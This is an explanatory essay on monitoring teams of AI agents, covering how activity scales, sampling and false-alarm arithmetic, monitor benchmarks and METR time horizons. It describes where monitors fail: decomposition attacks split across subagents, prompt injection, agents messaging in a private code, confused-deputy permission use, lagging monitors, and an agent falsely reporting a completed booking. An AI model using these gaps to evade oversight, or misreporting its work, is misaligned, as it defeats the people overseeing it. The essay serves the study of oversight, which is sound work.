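# From single AI tasks to agent teams that run companies: how activity grows and what happens to monitoring

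## What changes when agents work in teams

An AI agent is an AI model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. At each step it acts, for example by running a command, sending a message or making a payment, and then uses the result to choose the next step. Early agents mostly did one short job while a person watched. Agents now also work in teams, in parallel, for hours or days, and developers have put a few in charge of small businesses. This activity needs some kind of checking, but many people suspect that checking it as a whole becomes impractical. Whether they are right depends a lot on what "checking" and "as a whole" mean.

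Researchers have not settled on one definition of an agent. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a catalogue of thirty prominent products, screens for four properties rather than choosing a definition: the system works with little human input, pursues high-level goals (such as "make money"), changes things in the world through tools, and copes with vague instructions. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) contrasts agents with ordinary software by writing that "a process executes a program; an agent pursues a goal". A payroll program follows steps written in advance, which an auditor can read before it runs. An agent works out its steps as it goes, so nobody can inspect them beforehand and much of the checking has to happen during or after the run.

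### From one refund to a whole shop

Take an imaginary online shop that sells kitchenware. A customer writes that a kettle arrived cracked and asks for the money back. One agent handles this in three steps: it verifies the customer's identity, issues a refund of at most $100, and sends a confirmation. (The steps come from a worked example in Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide to testing agents by the company that makes the Claude models.)

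Each of those tool calls is an action. A turn is the work an agent does from when it starts until it next stops, whether it has finished, has a question, or is interrupted by somebody. The refund takes one turn. The trajectory is the full record of the run, in order. This one is short enough for a shop assistant to read in a minute, and contains the customer's message, the agent's written reasoning, the three actions, and the result of each.

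Even a complete trajectory can mislead, because it records what the agent wrote and did, which may differ from what happened. Anthropic therefore distinguishes the record from the outcome. For example, a flight-booking agent may end by announcing a booking when the airline's database has no reservation. Anyone checking the refund also has to look at the payment system.

Now suppose the owner hands the whole shop to agents for a week, with instructions to keep it running and not lose money. An orchestrator, an agent that splits up a goal and assigns the parts, has four subagents handle orders, prices, suppliers and customer mail. These agents are a team because their work is linked. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for Australia's industry department, counts agents as a multi-agent system only if they can affect what each other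 does or knows. Five refund agents that have no effect on each other are five single agents. In the shop, the supplier agent buys more kettles because the pricing agent marked them down and a rush of orders followed.

The joint record combines the trajectories of all five agents in time order. The industry has no standard term for it. *What is a trace?* (2025), an explainer for developers, uses "trace" for every step across all the agents in a session, while Anthropic uses the same word for the record of one attempt at a task. A firm that reports reviewing its agents' traces could therefore mean either.

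Listing events in time order is convenient, but it can mislead a reader about what caused them. If the supplier agent buys kettles two minutes after the price cut, the cut may have caused the purchase, or the agent may have had no information about the cut. Foster describes the events across several agents as a partial order, in which some events influenced others but many pairs have no connection. To tell whether one event influenced another, a reader needs to know what information each agent had when it acted. *Beyond Component Testing* (2026) argues that monitoring must therefore cover interaction events such as lost messages, conflicting instructions and handoffs that time out. A lost message looks normal in the sender's trajectory and doesn't appear in the receiver's, so a reader can detect it only by comparing the two.

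The shop is somewhat ahead of ordinary practice. Reid and colleagues consulted firms in 2026 and found few that had built agent teams on purpose. The main exception was coding, where commercial tools already start worker agents to do parts of a job in parallel.

### Four kinds of growth

People often talk about the growth of agent activity as though it were one quantity. It is at least four: more agents at once, longer runs, more actions an hour, and wider authority. Three of these multiply:

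actions = agents × hours × actions per agent per hour

If the shop's five agents work around the clock for seven days and each takes sixty actions an hour, they take 50,400 actions in total, compared with three for the refund. These numbers are invented but plausible. The week also amounts to 105 agent-workdays, where an agent-workday is eight hours of an agent's running time, regardless of how much it gets done. Doubling the number of agents, the hours and the speed would multiply the number of actions by eight.

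An increase in one factor can reduce another. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) points out that faster models finish the same work sooner and that subagents get more done at once, both of which make turns shorter. A firm's average turn could therefore get shorter while its total activity rose sharply. Turn lengths also vary widely. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the median turn at the start of 2026 lasted about 45 seconds, while roughly one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes.

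Running time also differs from the time horizon, a widely quoted measure of what models can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a skilled person would need. It measures how hard a task the model can manage. An agent with a five-hour horizon may finish a five-hour task much faster than a person would, or may never be given a task that long.

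More agents, longer runs and higher speed each create a different problem for monitoring. More agents produce more records and more links between them. In longer runs, a mistake can have effects long after it is made, so a wrong supplier price noted on Monday can still be shaping decisions on Sunday. Higher speed leaves less time to step in, and Reid and colleagues warn that a failure can spread through a system before a person can stop it.

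The formula does not include authority, which Foster distinguishes from capability. An agent may be able to send an email, spend money or delete a database without having permission to do so for every purpose. Suppose the owner raises the refund limit from $100 to $10,000, lets the supplier agent sign year-long contracts, and allows the orchestrator to hire a courier. The number of actions may stay the same, so a monitor that tracks only volume would not detect the change, even though the worst that could happen is now much worse. Activity can also rise with little cause for concern, as when stock lookups increase tenfold.

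The number of commits (saved changes to code) on GitHub, where much of the world's software is written, has grown very fast. The site received about one billion in all of 2025 and was receiving 275 million a week by mid-2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. The article attributes 2.6 million of the weekly total to Claude Code. The total also includes commits by other agents and by people, so it gives a rough sense of the load on reviewers but doesn't measure how much agents do.

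### What there is to watch

A monitor is a person, program or model that checks agent activity for errors or unwanted behaviour. It can examine each action separately, one agent's sequence of actions (its trajectory), or the joint record of all the agents in a team.

Checking individual actions takes few resources and can happen before any harm is done. But a simple rule that blocks every refund above $100 would let through forty refunds of $90 to one address under forty names. A monitor that reads the mail agent's whole trajectory has a fair chance of catching this pattern, and may also find out why the agent went along with it.

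Other problems don't show up in any single trajectory. Suppose the mail agent, following its instructions, is generous with replacement kettles, the supplier agent switches to a cheaper firm that delivers more slowly, and the pricing agent runs a promotion. Each action is sensible, but by Friday the shop has sold and promised many kettles that it cannot deliver. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, where many individually reasonable actions together cause harm and no single step is the decisive mistake.

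Catching it requires aggregate monitoring, which means watching the combined activity of all the agents over a whole run. Monitors can read the joint record or compute statistics from it. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) applies a tool from factory quality control, a chart that tracks a measurement over time and raises an alarm when it leaves its usual range. Agents' behaviour drifts as they interact, so the chart has to adapt its range. In the shop, a chart of kettles promised against kettles in stock would reveal the problem by midweek without anyone reading 50,400 actions, but someone would first have to think of charting that quantity.

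Coverage, the share of agent activity that a monitor examines, can be misleading when separate teams monitor different groups of agents. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a hypothetical firm with 45 customer-service agents in three groups of fifteen, each watched by a separate team with its own monitoring system. Even if each system had 100% coverage, the teams would miss a pattern that runs across all 45 agents, because no team sees all of them together.

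### Who can watch it

Three parties could monitor the agents: the user who gives them their goal, the firm that deploys them, and the provider of the underlying model. In a small shop the owner is both user and firm, but in a large company the user and the people who deploy the agents are different, and often work in different departments.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) describes two ways users oversee agents. In real-time monitoring, the user follows the action log or the written reasoning and pauses the agent if necessary. In post hoc review, the user checks and corrects the finished output. Users are less likely to watch live when agents work in teams. In *The Code Agent Orchestra*, a talk for programmers, Osmani (2026) compares working with a single agent to pair programming and working with several to managing a team, where the programmer plans the work, hands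 it out and checks in now and then. He also recommends layers, with subagents that start their own subagents, so that the top agent never handles the details below. This keeps the top agent's working memory uncluttered, but it also means that a user who relies on its summaries is reading an account by an agent that did not see the work.

The firm is better placed to monitor the team because it can log every agent and compare the logs with its stock, bank account and complaints. It may not do so, since by default the information is spread across separate agents' contexts. Reid and colleagues list the lack of any single record of the whole as a risk factor in its own right. If a customer's own agent sends a complaint, or an agent answers the supplier's sales desk, that agent is also part of the system, but the firm sees only its messages.

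A model provider sees a small part of many deployments. Anthropic can analyse individual tool calls from thousands of customers through its public API, which customers' software uses to send requests to the model, but it has no reliable way to join those calls into sessions. It cannot tell whether a person later reviews the result, or whether a financial trade that the model orders goes through. Privacy rules also keep its staff from reading the underlying data by hand. In Claude Code, its own product, the company can follow a piece of work from start to finish. For the kitchenware shop, the provider might see a refund and a purchase order without being able to tell that they belong to the same run. If the agents use models from several companies, each company sees only its share. However, the provider could notice the same odd behaviour across hundreds of unrelated shops, which the kitchenware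 shop could not do.

### Two versions of the claim

People conflate two versions of the claim that monitoring everything together becomes impractical. The weaker version is that people cannot read all the activity, and the stronger is that no monitor, human or machine, can judge all of it together.

Foster states the weak version of the claim, that a person may be able to supervise one agent in detail but not hundreds. At ten seconds an action, the shop's week of activity would take 140 hours to read, or three and a half full-time jobs. Four people could just about do it, but paying them would leave the owner little reason to use agents. So for a small team, "cannot" means that full review costs too much to be worthwhile, and it becomes literally impossible only as the number of agents grows. The relevant evidence is mostly measurements of how many actions agents take, how fast people read,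 and what reviewers actually do under load. Reid and colleagues use the term oversight saturation for the state in which there is more to review than people can take in, and they describe how repeated approval requests wear reviewers down until they approve by reflex.

If the weak version is true, not much follows from it alone. Nobody reads every card payment a bank handles, either. Anthropic argues that good oversight means being able to step in when it matters, and doesn't require approving every action. Foster would put hard limits outside the agent, such as a budget control, which can stop a payment whatever the agent proposes, even if nobody reads the agent's activity.

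The strong version would be much worse news, because extra staff and faster machines would not help. Its best support is what Reid and colleagues call oversight illegibility, where every agent's log may be readable while the planning behind a joint decision is scattered across many contexts and handoffs. Testing the strong version means giving a monitor the complete joint record of a run in which the testers know what went wrong and seeing whether it finds the problem, rather than counting actions. The test also needs runs in which nothing went wrong, to measure the false-alarm rate (the share of harmless actions or trajectories that the monitor flags), because a monitor that flags everything would catch every harm but be useless.

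Foster reports that automatic methods still cannot reliably identify which agent and which step caused a team's failure, even with frontier models. This only partly supports the strong version, because finding the cause of a failure is harder than noticing the failure. The shop's owner can see that it has oversold its kettles and stop the promotion that same afternoon without knowing which agent caused the problem.

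Neither version implies the other. If two agents swap fifty messages in a private code, people can read the whole record but can't judge it. No person could read a million stock lookups, but a ten-line script can check them. A count can establish the weak version for a given deployment. The strong version says that no monitor can do the job, which no number of failed monitors can prove, though one monitor that works on a comparable team would seriously weaken it. Evidence can answer a narrower question, which is whether the best available monitors still miss a particular kind of harm from a particular kind of team, at a false-alarm rate the people in charge could accept.

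## How the monitoring load grows: the theory

To estimate whether people could read all the activity, suppose a company runs 30,000 agents at once, around the clock. Each agent takes one action every 20 seconds, and each action adds 500 tokens to the record. (A token is the unit of text that language models read and write, roughly three quarters of an English word.) The number of agents has a basis in usage records. The other two figures are round guesses, and readers can easily redo the arithmetic with different ones.

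### One day of 30,000 agents

A day has 86,400 seconds, so each agent takes 4,320 actions a day and the whole fleet takes about 130 million. Reading them at ten seconds each, the same speed as for the kitchenware shop, would take 360,000 hours, or one eight-hour day for 45,000 people.

Full human review takes one and a half readers for every agent, and this ratio is more informative than the total. Someone who reads an action in ten seconds can keep up with two agents that each act every twenty seconds, but the agents run around the clock, so each pair needs three shifts of readers. The ratio is the same for any number of agents, so ten agents need fifteen readers and a million need a million and a half. Reading grows in proportion to activity, and at this pace full human review is a bad deal even for a single agent. Growth only affects whether a firm could tolerate it. A firm might hire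 fifteen people to watch ten agents if the work were delicate enough, but no firm will hire 45,000 people to watch 30,000 agents.

A machine reader has a different limit, the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at one time. If the window holds a million tokens, one agent's day of 2.16 million tokens fills about two windows. The fleet's joint record of 65 billion tokens fills about 65,000, so it must be split up or summarised before any model can judge it.

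A summariser can lose important information whether it condenses the whole day at once or works in stages. To fit the day into one window, it could spend 33 tokens on each agent, which is about 25 words for 4,320 actions. If it summarised agents, then teams, then departments, it would have to choose what to keep at every stage before seeing what the other agents did. It might leave out "downloaded the customer list" because the action looks routine in one agent's summary, but that action would matter more if another agent had opened an outside file-sharing account the same afternoon.

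### Reading a sample

Auditors who can't read everything read a sample. If a monitor examines a random share s of all actions, and k of the actions are bad, the chance that it catches at least one is

1 − (1 − s)^k

because each bad action escapes with probability 1 − s, and all k have to escape for the monitor to find nothing.

| Bad actions in the day | Chance that a 1% sample catches one (450 readers) | Chance that a 10% sample catches one (4,500 readers) |
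|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% |
| 10 | 10% | 65% |
| 100 | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 300 | 95% | over 99.9% |

Sampling is better at finding repeated bad actions than single ones. It will probably catch an agent that pads hundreds of invoices, but it will probably miss a single deletion of the only backup. It also finds repeated bad actions late, since a 1% sample turns up the first one after about a hundred have happened, on average. A firm can tolerate that delay if the bad actions are $90 refunds.

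The formula assumes that the reviewer recognises every bad action on sight. Recognising only half of them has the same effect as halving the sample, and the 63% drops to 39%. Tired reviewers may do worse. The formula also assumes that each bad action looks bad on its own. If a reviewer must see two particular actions together to notice the harm, a 1% sample of single actions has a one in 10,000 chance of containing both. If it takes four actions, the chance is one in 100 million.

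Sampling whole teams rather than individual actions partly fixes this. A firm that reads everything done by 1% of its teams needs the same 450 readers, and they see each team's actions together. But they learn nothing about the other 99% of teams, and they still miss harm that results from several teams' combined actions.

### Rare harm and false alarms

The obvious improvement is to have a model read every trajectory and pass only the suspicious ones to people, as some developers already do. But serious misbehaviour is presumably rare, so most of the trajectories the model flags would be false alarms.

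Suppose, again for illustration, that a monitor flags 90% of bad trajectories and 0.1% of harmless ones, and that one trajectory in 100,000 is bad. Bayes' rule gives the share of alerts that are real:

(0.9 × 0.00001) / (0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.9%

In whole numbers, ten million trajectories include 100 bad ones. The monitor flags 90 of these and about 10,000 harmless ones, so someone who opens an alert at random has less than one chance in a hundred of finding a bad trajectory.

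The monitor is still useful because it greatly reduces how much people have to read. If each agent's day counts as one trajectory, the monitor raises about 30 alerts a day. Reading a flagged trajectory in full takes twelve hours, so the alerts are work for 45 people instead of the original 45,000, and they would find a real case about every four days. The job sounds miserable, but a company with 30,000 agents could easily pay for it.

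The assumed 0.1% false-alarm rate is more worrying. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) tested 17 monitor configurations on about 6,200 synthetic agent trajectories. When allowed to flag up to 10% of harmless trajectories, a hundred times the assumed rate, the better monitors caught about 95% of decomposition attacks, in which a user splits a harmful job into innocent-looking requests. In the worked example, a 10% false-alarm rate would mean 3,000 false alarms a day and 4,500 readers, and about one alert in ten thousand would be real.

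A firm can't always lower the false-alarm rate by raising the alarm threshold. These monitors score suspicion from 1 to 10. If a monitor gives a 10 to some share of harmless trajectories, its false-alarm rate can't fall below that share unless it never raises an alarm. One monitor that did very well on decomposition attacks could not get below a 63% false-alarm rate on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in an email or other material that the agent reads.

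Alerts would take less work to check if they pointed to the right place in a long trajectory. Pramod and colleagues tested whether they do by marking a window in each harmful trajectory, from when the agent first commits to anything harmful until it carries out the overall goal. On decomposition attacks, even the best monitor raised its first flag inside the window only about half the time. Most of the misplaced flags came too early.

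Test results can hide the problem of rarity. If half the trajectories in a test are bad, a monitor that catches 95% of bad trajectories and falsely flags 10% of good ones looks excellent, because nine in ten of its alerts are real. When only one trajectory in 100,000 is bad, about one in ten thousand of the same monitor's alerts is real, as calculated above. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues avoid scores that depend on how common misuse is, and argue that the permitted false-alarm rate should be based on how many alerts can be reviewed.

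### Why the parts have to be joined

The analysis so far treats each trajectory as good or bad by itself. One decomposition attack in the benchmark shows how that can go wrong. The user asks an agent to find a company's staff portal, draft an email from the IT department, open an email account, send the email to employees, save the replies in a spreadsheet, and log in to the portal. Most of these steps are ordinary office tasks, but together they amount to password theft. Because one agent does them all, a monitor that reads the whole trajectory might detect the theft.

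Suppose an orchestrator gives each request to a different subagent. Pramod and colleagues point out that no single subagent's trajectory then amounts to the theft, and only the joint record does. A monitor that carefully reads every subagent's trajectory, but one at a time, does no better than one that reads single messages and never the conversation. This is a deduction from their definitions, since the benchmark contains no agent teams, but it's hard to see where it could fail.

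They also offer a shortcut, which is to start with the orchestrator's trajectory. The orchestrator sent out every request, so its trajectory contains the whole plan. This works well when the harm starts with the orchestrator. It helps much less in the kitchenware shop, where the overselling grew out of separate decisions by the mail, supplier and pricing agents, and the orchestrator may never have given an instruction that looked wrong.

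When no single trajectory contains the whole plan, a monitor has to compare trajectories, and the number of possible comparisons grows faster than the number of agents. A group of n agents forms n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so 5 agents form 10 pairs and 30,000 agents form about 450 million. Doubling the number of agents doubles the amount to read but roughly quadruples the number of pairs.

Kaminka and Bowling (2001), in *Towards Robust Teams with Many Agents*, warn that the number of hypotheses a monitor has to consider can grow exponentially with the number of agents. If each agent might be following any one of three plans, five agents allow 243 combinations and twenty allow about 3.5 billion. But a monitor doesn't necessarily have to check each combination separately. For one monitoring task, detecting disagreements among team members, Kaminka and Bowling present a method they describe as highly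 scalable.

Splitting up the monitoring throws most of the pairs away. Take the hypothetical firm with 45 customer-service agents in three separately monitored groups of fifteen. The agents form 990 pairs, of which only 315 lie within a group. No monitoring team can see both sides of the other 675. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* describes a similar gap on the screens where people approve agents' work: each agent's screen lists some of the tools in use, and none shows the full chain when one agent's work sets off another's. (Generative AI helped draft that list of threats, so this is a plausible failure rather than a measured one.)

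Still, the pair count overstates the difficulty. The fleet takes 130 million actions a day, so even if every action were a message to another agent, most of the 450 million pairs would exchange nothing that day. If the agents work in separate teams of five, only 60,000 pairs lie inside a team. A monitor can also often find a shared pattern without comparing pairs. Forty refunds to one address become obvious once a program sorts refunds by address, but someone has to think of sorting them that way. The full pair count matters most for harms nobody has thought of, because the monitor can't know which agents to compare.

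### What it costs a machine to read

The case that monitoring can keep up is stronger than these numbers suggest, and much of it rests on how agents work. A language model's working memory is its context, so an agent rereads its whole context at every step. Take a run of 2,000 steps at 500 tokens each, which lasts about eleven hours at the pace of the worked example and just fills a million-token window. The agent reads 500 tokens at the first step, 1,000 at the second and a million at the last. In total it reads

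500 × (1 + 2 + … + 2,000) ≈ 1 billion tokens

A monitor that reads the finished trajectory once reads a million tokens, a thousandth of what the agent read. This fraction shrinks as runs get longer, because the agent's reading grows with the square of the number of steps, while the monitor's grows linearly.

This exaggerates the saving in money because most of the agent's billion tokens are cached, meaning the provider keeps the results of earlier processing and charges less to reuse them. If a cached token costs a tenth as much as a fresh one, the monitor's reading costs about 1% as much as the agent's, rather than 0.1%. At an assumed price of one dollar per million tokens, a single reading of everything the fleet did in a day would cost about $65,000, or roughly two dollars an agent, which is very little compared with 45,000 salaries.

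The saving depends on reading only once, though, which means reading actions after they have taken effect. A monitor that judges every action before it takes effect, with all the earlier context in view, has to reread about as much as the agent does. Pramod and colleagues derive the same squared growth for monitors of this kind, but add that in practice the gap is usually smaller than the worst case.

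A firm can compromise by having the monitor reread everything so far only once every 100 steps. The monitor then reads about 10.5 million tokens over the run, 1% of the agent's total, but it can be 33 minutes behind. In the benchmark, the median harm window was ten messages for decomposition attacks and two for prompt injection. An action there usually takes about three messages (an announcement, a tool call and a result), so ten messages is three or four actions, or about a minute at the worked example's pace. A monitor running half an hour behind would raise the alarm after the passwords were gone.

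Smaller models can make live monitoring cheaper, since prices per token differ roughly tenfold between commercial model tiers. Pramod and colleagues measured how model size affects detection using the AUC, the chance that a monitor rates a random bad trajectory as more suspicious than a random harmless one (0.5 is no better than guessing). On decomposition attacks, monitors that read the whole conversation stayed at 0.90 or above even with a model of two billion parameters. On prompt injection, the best of these whole-conversation designs fell from 0.98 to 0.81 as the model shrank from 27 billion parameters to two billion. A small monitor may therefore be adequate for one kind of harm but noticeably worse for another.

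So having machines read every trajectory is probably affordable. That answers mainly the weak version of the claim, because reading 30,000 trajectories separately is not the same as judging them together, and the joint record is still 65,000 windows long.

### Shrinking what needs watching

A firm can also place hard limits on its agents so that most of their actions don't need review. Foster puts these limits outside the agent because engineers then have to verify only the small mechanism that enforces them. He notes that proving the agent itself safe would mean ruling out harm under every plan it might come up with, which may be intractable.

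Suppose 95% of the fleet's actions happen inside a sandbox, a computing environment that nothing can leave. The remaining 5% is 6.5 million actions a day, which would take 2,250 people to read at ten seconds each. If only one in a thousand of the fleet's actions does something the firm can't undo, 45 people could read and approve every one of those before it goes ahead. That would cover 30,000 agents for the cost of a small department. These shares are invented, but a firm has much more control over them than over how fast people read, because it decides what its agents may do.

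Permissions also reduce the number of pairs to monitor, because two agents that can't message each other and share no files or customers have few ways to cause harm together.

In a team, however, one agent can make use of another's permissions. An agent that isn't allowed to make payments can ask one that is to pay for something. Security engineers call the second agent a confused deputy, because it uses its own authority on behalf of someone who has less. Foster argues that an agent that delegates a task should be able to pass on only part of its permissions and budget, and to take them back later. If a firm hasn't built this, it should probably assume that the team can do anything that any of its members can do. Narrow permissions also make agents less useful. An owner who wants agents to run a shop, for example, has to let at least one of them buy the goods it sells.

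### Directing many agents is not monitoring them

One person can operate several robots at once, and researchers in human-robot interaction have a formula for how many. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, proposed a measure called fan-out in 2003. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, put it this way:

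fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1

Neglect time is how long a person can expect to ignore a robot before its performance drops below some threshold. Interaction time is how long it takes to bring the robot back to peak performance. If an AI agent works alone for 30 minutes and then needs five minutes of attention, one person can direct seven of them. If it works alone for five hours and still needs five minutes, one person can direct 61. On this account, longer runs make supervision easier, though people usually fear the opposite.

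Crandall and colleagues present the formula as an upper bound for identical robots that work independently. Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* describes how to measure fan-out, and the numbers from experiments are modest. *Plan or not* (2014) reports a fan-out of 1.66 for a search-and-rescue robot that couldn't plan and 2.30 for one that could. *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) says that Olsen and Wood's user studies found diminishing returns beyond about eight simulated robots, though some other tasks show no such plateau. The formula is still in use. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of drone pilots, used it to choose fleets of 5, 10 and 15 drones.

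Real supervisors fall short of the bound for several reasons. Olsen and Goodrich observe that each interaction takes more effort as fan-out rises, because the person has more robots to keep in mind. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues object that the formula ignores false alarms in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions* (2010). An average workload also doesn't show when several robots need help at once. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) estimates from trials with a single robot that ten robots would occupy between 8.5% and 31% of one operator's time, depending on the task, but cautions that this does not limit how many alerts arrive at once or how long they wait. Simultaneous alerts may be especially likely with AI agents that share a model, since one bad update could affect all of them in the same minute.

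Even if all of that could be fixed, fan-out would still be the wrong measure for monitoring, because neglect time depends on how well the agent does its task. An agent that fills every order perfectly while copying customer records to a stranger has a very long neglect time. Even progress on the task can mislead, as Olsen and Goodrich show with a robot that is quickly approaching its target but driving into a dead end.

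Olsen and Goodrich define a robot's attention demand as the fraction of a person's time that it takes up. Fan-out is one divided by that fraction, so a higher fan-out means less attention per agent. Someone who directs 61 agents gives each of them a sixty-first of their time, or 1.6%. If they spent all of that time reading, at twice the speed the agents act, they would cover about 3% of the activity. The formula gives the amount of neglect that the work can tolerate, whereas a monitor's job is to find out what the agents did while they were neglected.

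Directing many agents can also take less effort than monitoring them, because one command can go to all of them. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), on military robot swarms, notes that an operator's effort grows in proportion to the number of robots when they work independently, but that sending one command to many robots reduces the effort for each. One instruction can likewise start a thousand AI agents, but each may carry it out differently and so need separate monitoring.

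*Interactive Execution Monitoring of Agent Teams* (Wilkins, Lee and Berry, 2011) deals more directly with monitoring. It describes software assistants built for a person responsible for a team. One setting was an army operation with hundreds of people, robots and vehicles. The assistants alert the person when a reported event threatens the plan or endangers team members, and they weigh the value of each alert to avoid overloading the person. This requires a plan to compare events against. AI agents often plan as they go, so a monitor may have to work out what the plan was before it can tell whether anything has gone wrong.

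### How large a team should be

All these calculations take the number of agents as given, but an owner who finds a large team hard to monitor could run a smaller one. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) works out the best team size with a model from the economics of incentives.

An owner employs n identical agents. Each chooses an effort e, at a cost of ½ce². The owner can't see anyone's effort and sees only a noisy total:

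y = e₁ + e₂ + … + eₙ + noise, where the noise has variance G(n)σ²

Here σ² is the basic uncertainty of measurement, and G(n) describes how the noise grows with the team. Ray assumes that G(n) grows more than proportionally with n. The owner pays each agent a fixed sum plus a bonus of b for every unit of y. The agents dislike risk, and r measures how much. One reason Ray gives for this dislike is that a very low payoff could exhaust an agent's budget and shut it down. The owner therefore has to compensate the agents for random swings in their pay.

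For a team of fixed size the best bonus is

b = q / (1 + rcG(n)σ²)

where q is the price of a unit of output. Larger teams are noisier, so the owner offers a weaker bonus and gets less effort from each agent. If the owner can choose the size as well, the best team shrinks when measurement gets noisier, effort gets more expensive or the agents get more averse to risk. In the simple case where G(n) = An², the best size is

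n = 1 / √(Arcσ²)

so four times the noise variance means half the team. The best bonus in this case is q/2 however noisy the measurement is. Ray calls this the invariance property and proves that it holds if and only if G is a power function of n. When measurement gets worse, the owner cuts the team and leaves the bonus alone.

Ray then adds a supervisor, which may be an AI agent. The supervisor does an amount m of monitoring, at a cost of k per unit, which reduces the variance of the noise to G(n)σ²/m. The owner can't see m either, so the supervisor also needs a bonus. Cheaper supervision supports larger teams, and if G(n) = An², halving k doubles the best team size. In that case, the supervisor is worth having only if the best team with it is more than twice as large as the best team without it. For a team of fixed size, the supervisor is worth having at moderate levels of noise. When there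 is little noise, a simple mechanical monitor is enough, and when there is a lot, motivating the supervisor costs too much. He also finds that the best supervisors should oversee the best workers.

*Monitoring Teams* (Halac, Kremer and Winter, 2024) studies the related problem of dividing agents into monitored groups when each group yields one joint signal and monitoring capacity is limited. It shows that a principal who wants everyone working to be the only possible outcome always uses the full capacity, whereas a principal who accepts it as one of several possible outcomes may not.

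Ray's result is a useful reminder that team size is a choice, but it can't support the claim that monitoring becomes impractical, because Ray assumes a version of that claim. If the measurement errors for different agents were independent, the variance would grow in proportion to n, and the model without a supervisor would have no finite optimal team size. The limit comes entirely from the assumption that the variance grows faster than n. Ray gives reasons for this assumption, such as agents adapting independently and coordination problems, but no measurements.

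Ray's model also defines monitoring narrowly. The supervisor estimates how much work a team has done, and the worst an agent can do is slack off. The model leaves out single disastrous acts, the case where sampling also did worst.

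## Controlled tests of long runs and agent teams

The arithmetic on the fleet of 30,000 agents relied on assumptions about their behaviour, and Ray assumed that measurement gets much noisier as teams grow. Controlled tests can replace some assumptions like these with measurements. Researchers give agents the same tasks under the same conditions and change one thing at a time, such as the model or the number of agents. The most important results for monitoring are how long a job an agent can manage before it tends to fail and whether a team fails less often than a single agent.

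### How METR measures a time horizon

Time horizons come from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR first measures how long each task takes people, as its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. It pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do the task as fast as they can. It takes the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average would. Where it has no reliable timings, it uses estimates. The tasks in the original set took people between one second and 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025).

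The model then tries the same tasks, six times each, which makes about 1,000 runs. (In the original version it was about eight attempts per task, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* notes.) Finally, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that predicts the chance of success from the logarithm of the human time. One way to write it is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the fraction is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon.

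Because t is human time, h is not the agent's running time. METR says agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, partly because they take fewer actions. Repeating a task doesn't lengthen the horizon either, because METR treats a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An agent that checks stock levels all year therefore produces an enormous trajectory without needing a long horizon, and nobody can convert a horizon into a number of actions to monitor.

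A model with a 50% success rate may also do much better on some tasks than on others. GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### From four minutes to a working week

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives METR's estimates for models up to Claude Opus 4.6. METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026.

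| Model | Released or added | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | May 2026 | at least 16 hours |

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and perhaps faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged the set of tasks and estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024. The horizon grows about 3.3 times a year at the first rate and about 17 times a year at the second.

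Most of the disagreement comes from the starting date. In Lee's series, the horizon doubled about every six months from GPT-4 to o1, every four months from o1 to GPT-5, and every three months from GPT-5 to Claude Opus 4.6, so a line that starts in 2019 averages slow years with fast ones. The task sets also differ. METR re-estimated only 14 of 33 models in January, since some of the others were no longer available or would have needed big changes to the software that connects them to tools. Its joined series, which has a doubling time of 196 days, therefore combines old results for older models with new results for newer ones.

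The scale may also be uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks between two and 30 minutes long are almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Most of the increase from GPT-4 to o1 was within this easier range. If Fithian is right, the later and faster growth is more impressive than it looks on the chart.

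In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) tested a different weakness: METR treats its figures for how long tasks take people as exact. Allowing for uncertainty in these figures changed the doubling times by less than 10%. The horizons themselves were less certain, because a systematic error as large as the spread in people's times would raise or lower them by a factor of 2.3. Harder tasks may also have attracted more skilled people, which could change the doubling time, but the published data don't allow a test of this.

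The tasks had also become too easy for the newest models. METR needs some tasks that a model fails, or it can't tell at what task length the model's success rate falls. Its confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon ran from five hours to 66. The horizon was doubling every eight months after GPT-5 if the true value was five hours, and every six weeks if it was 66. METR labels all measurements above 16 hours on this task set unreliable.

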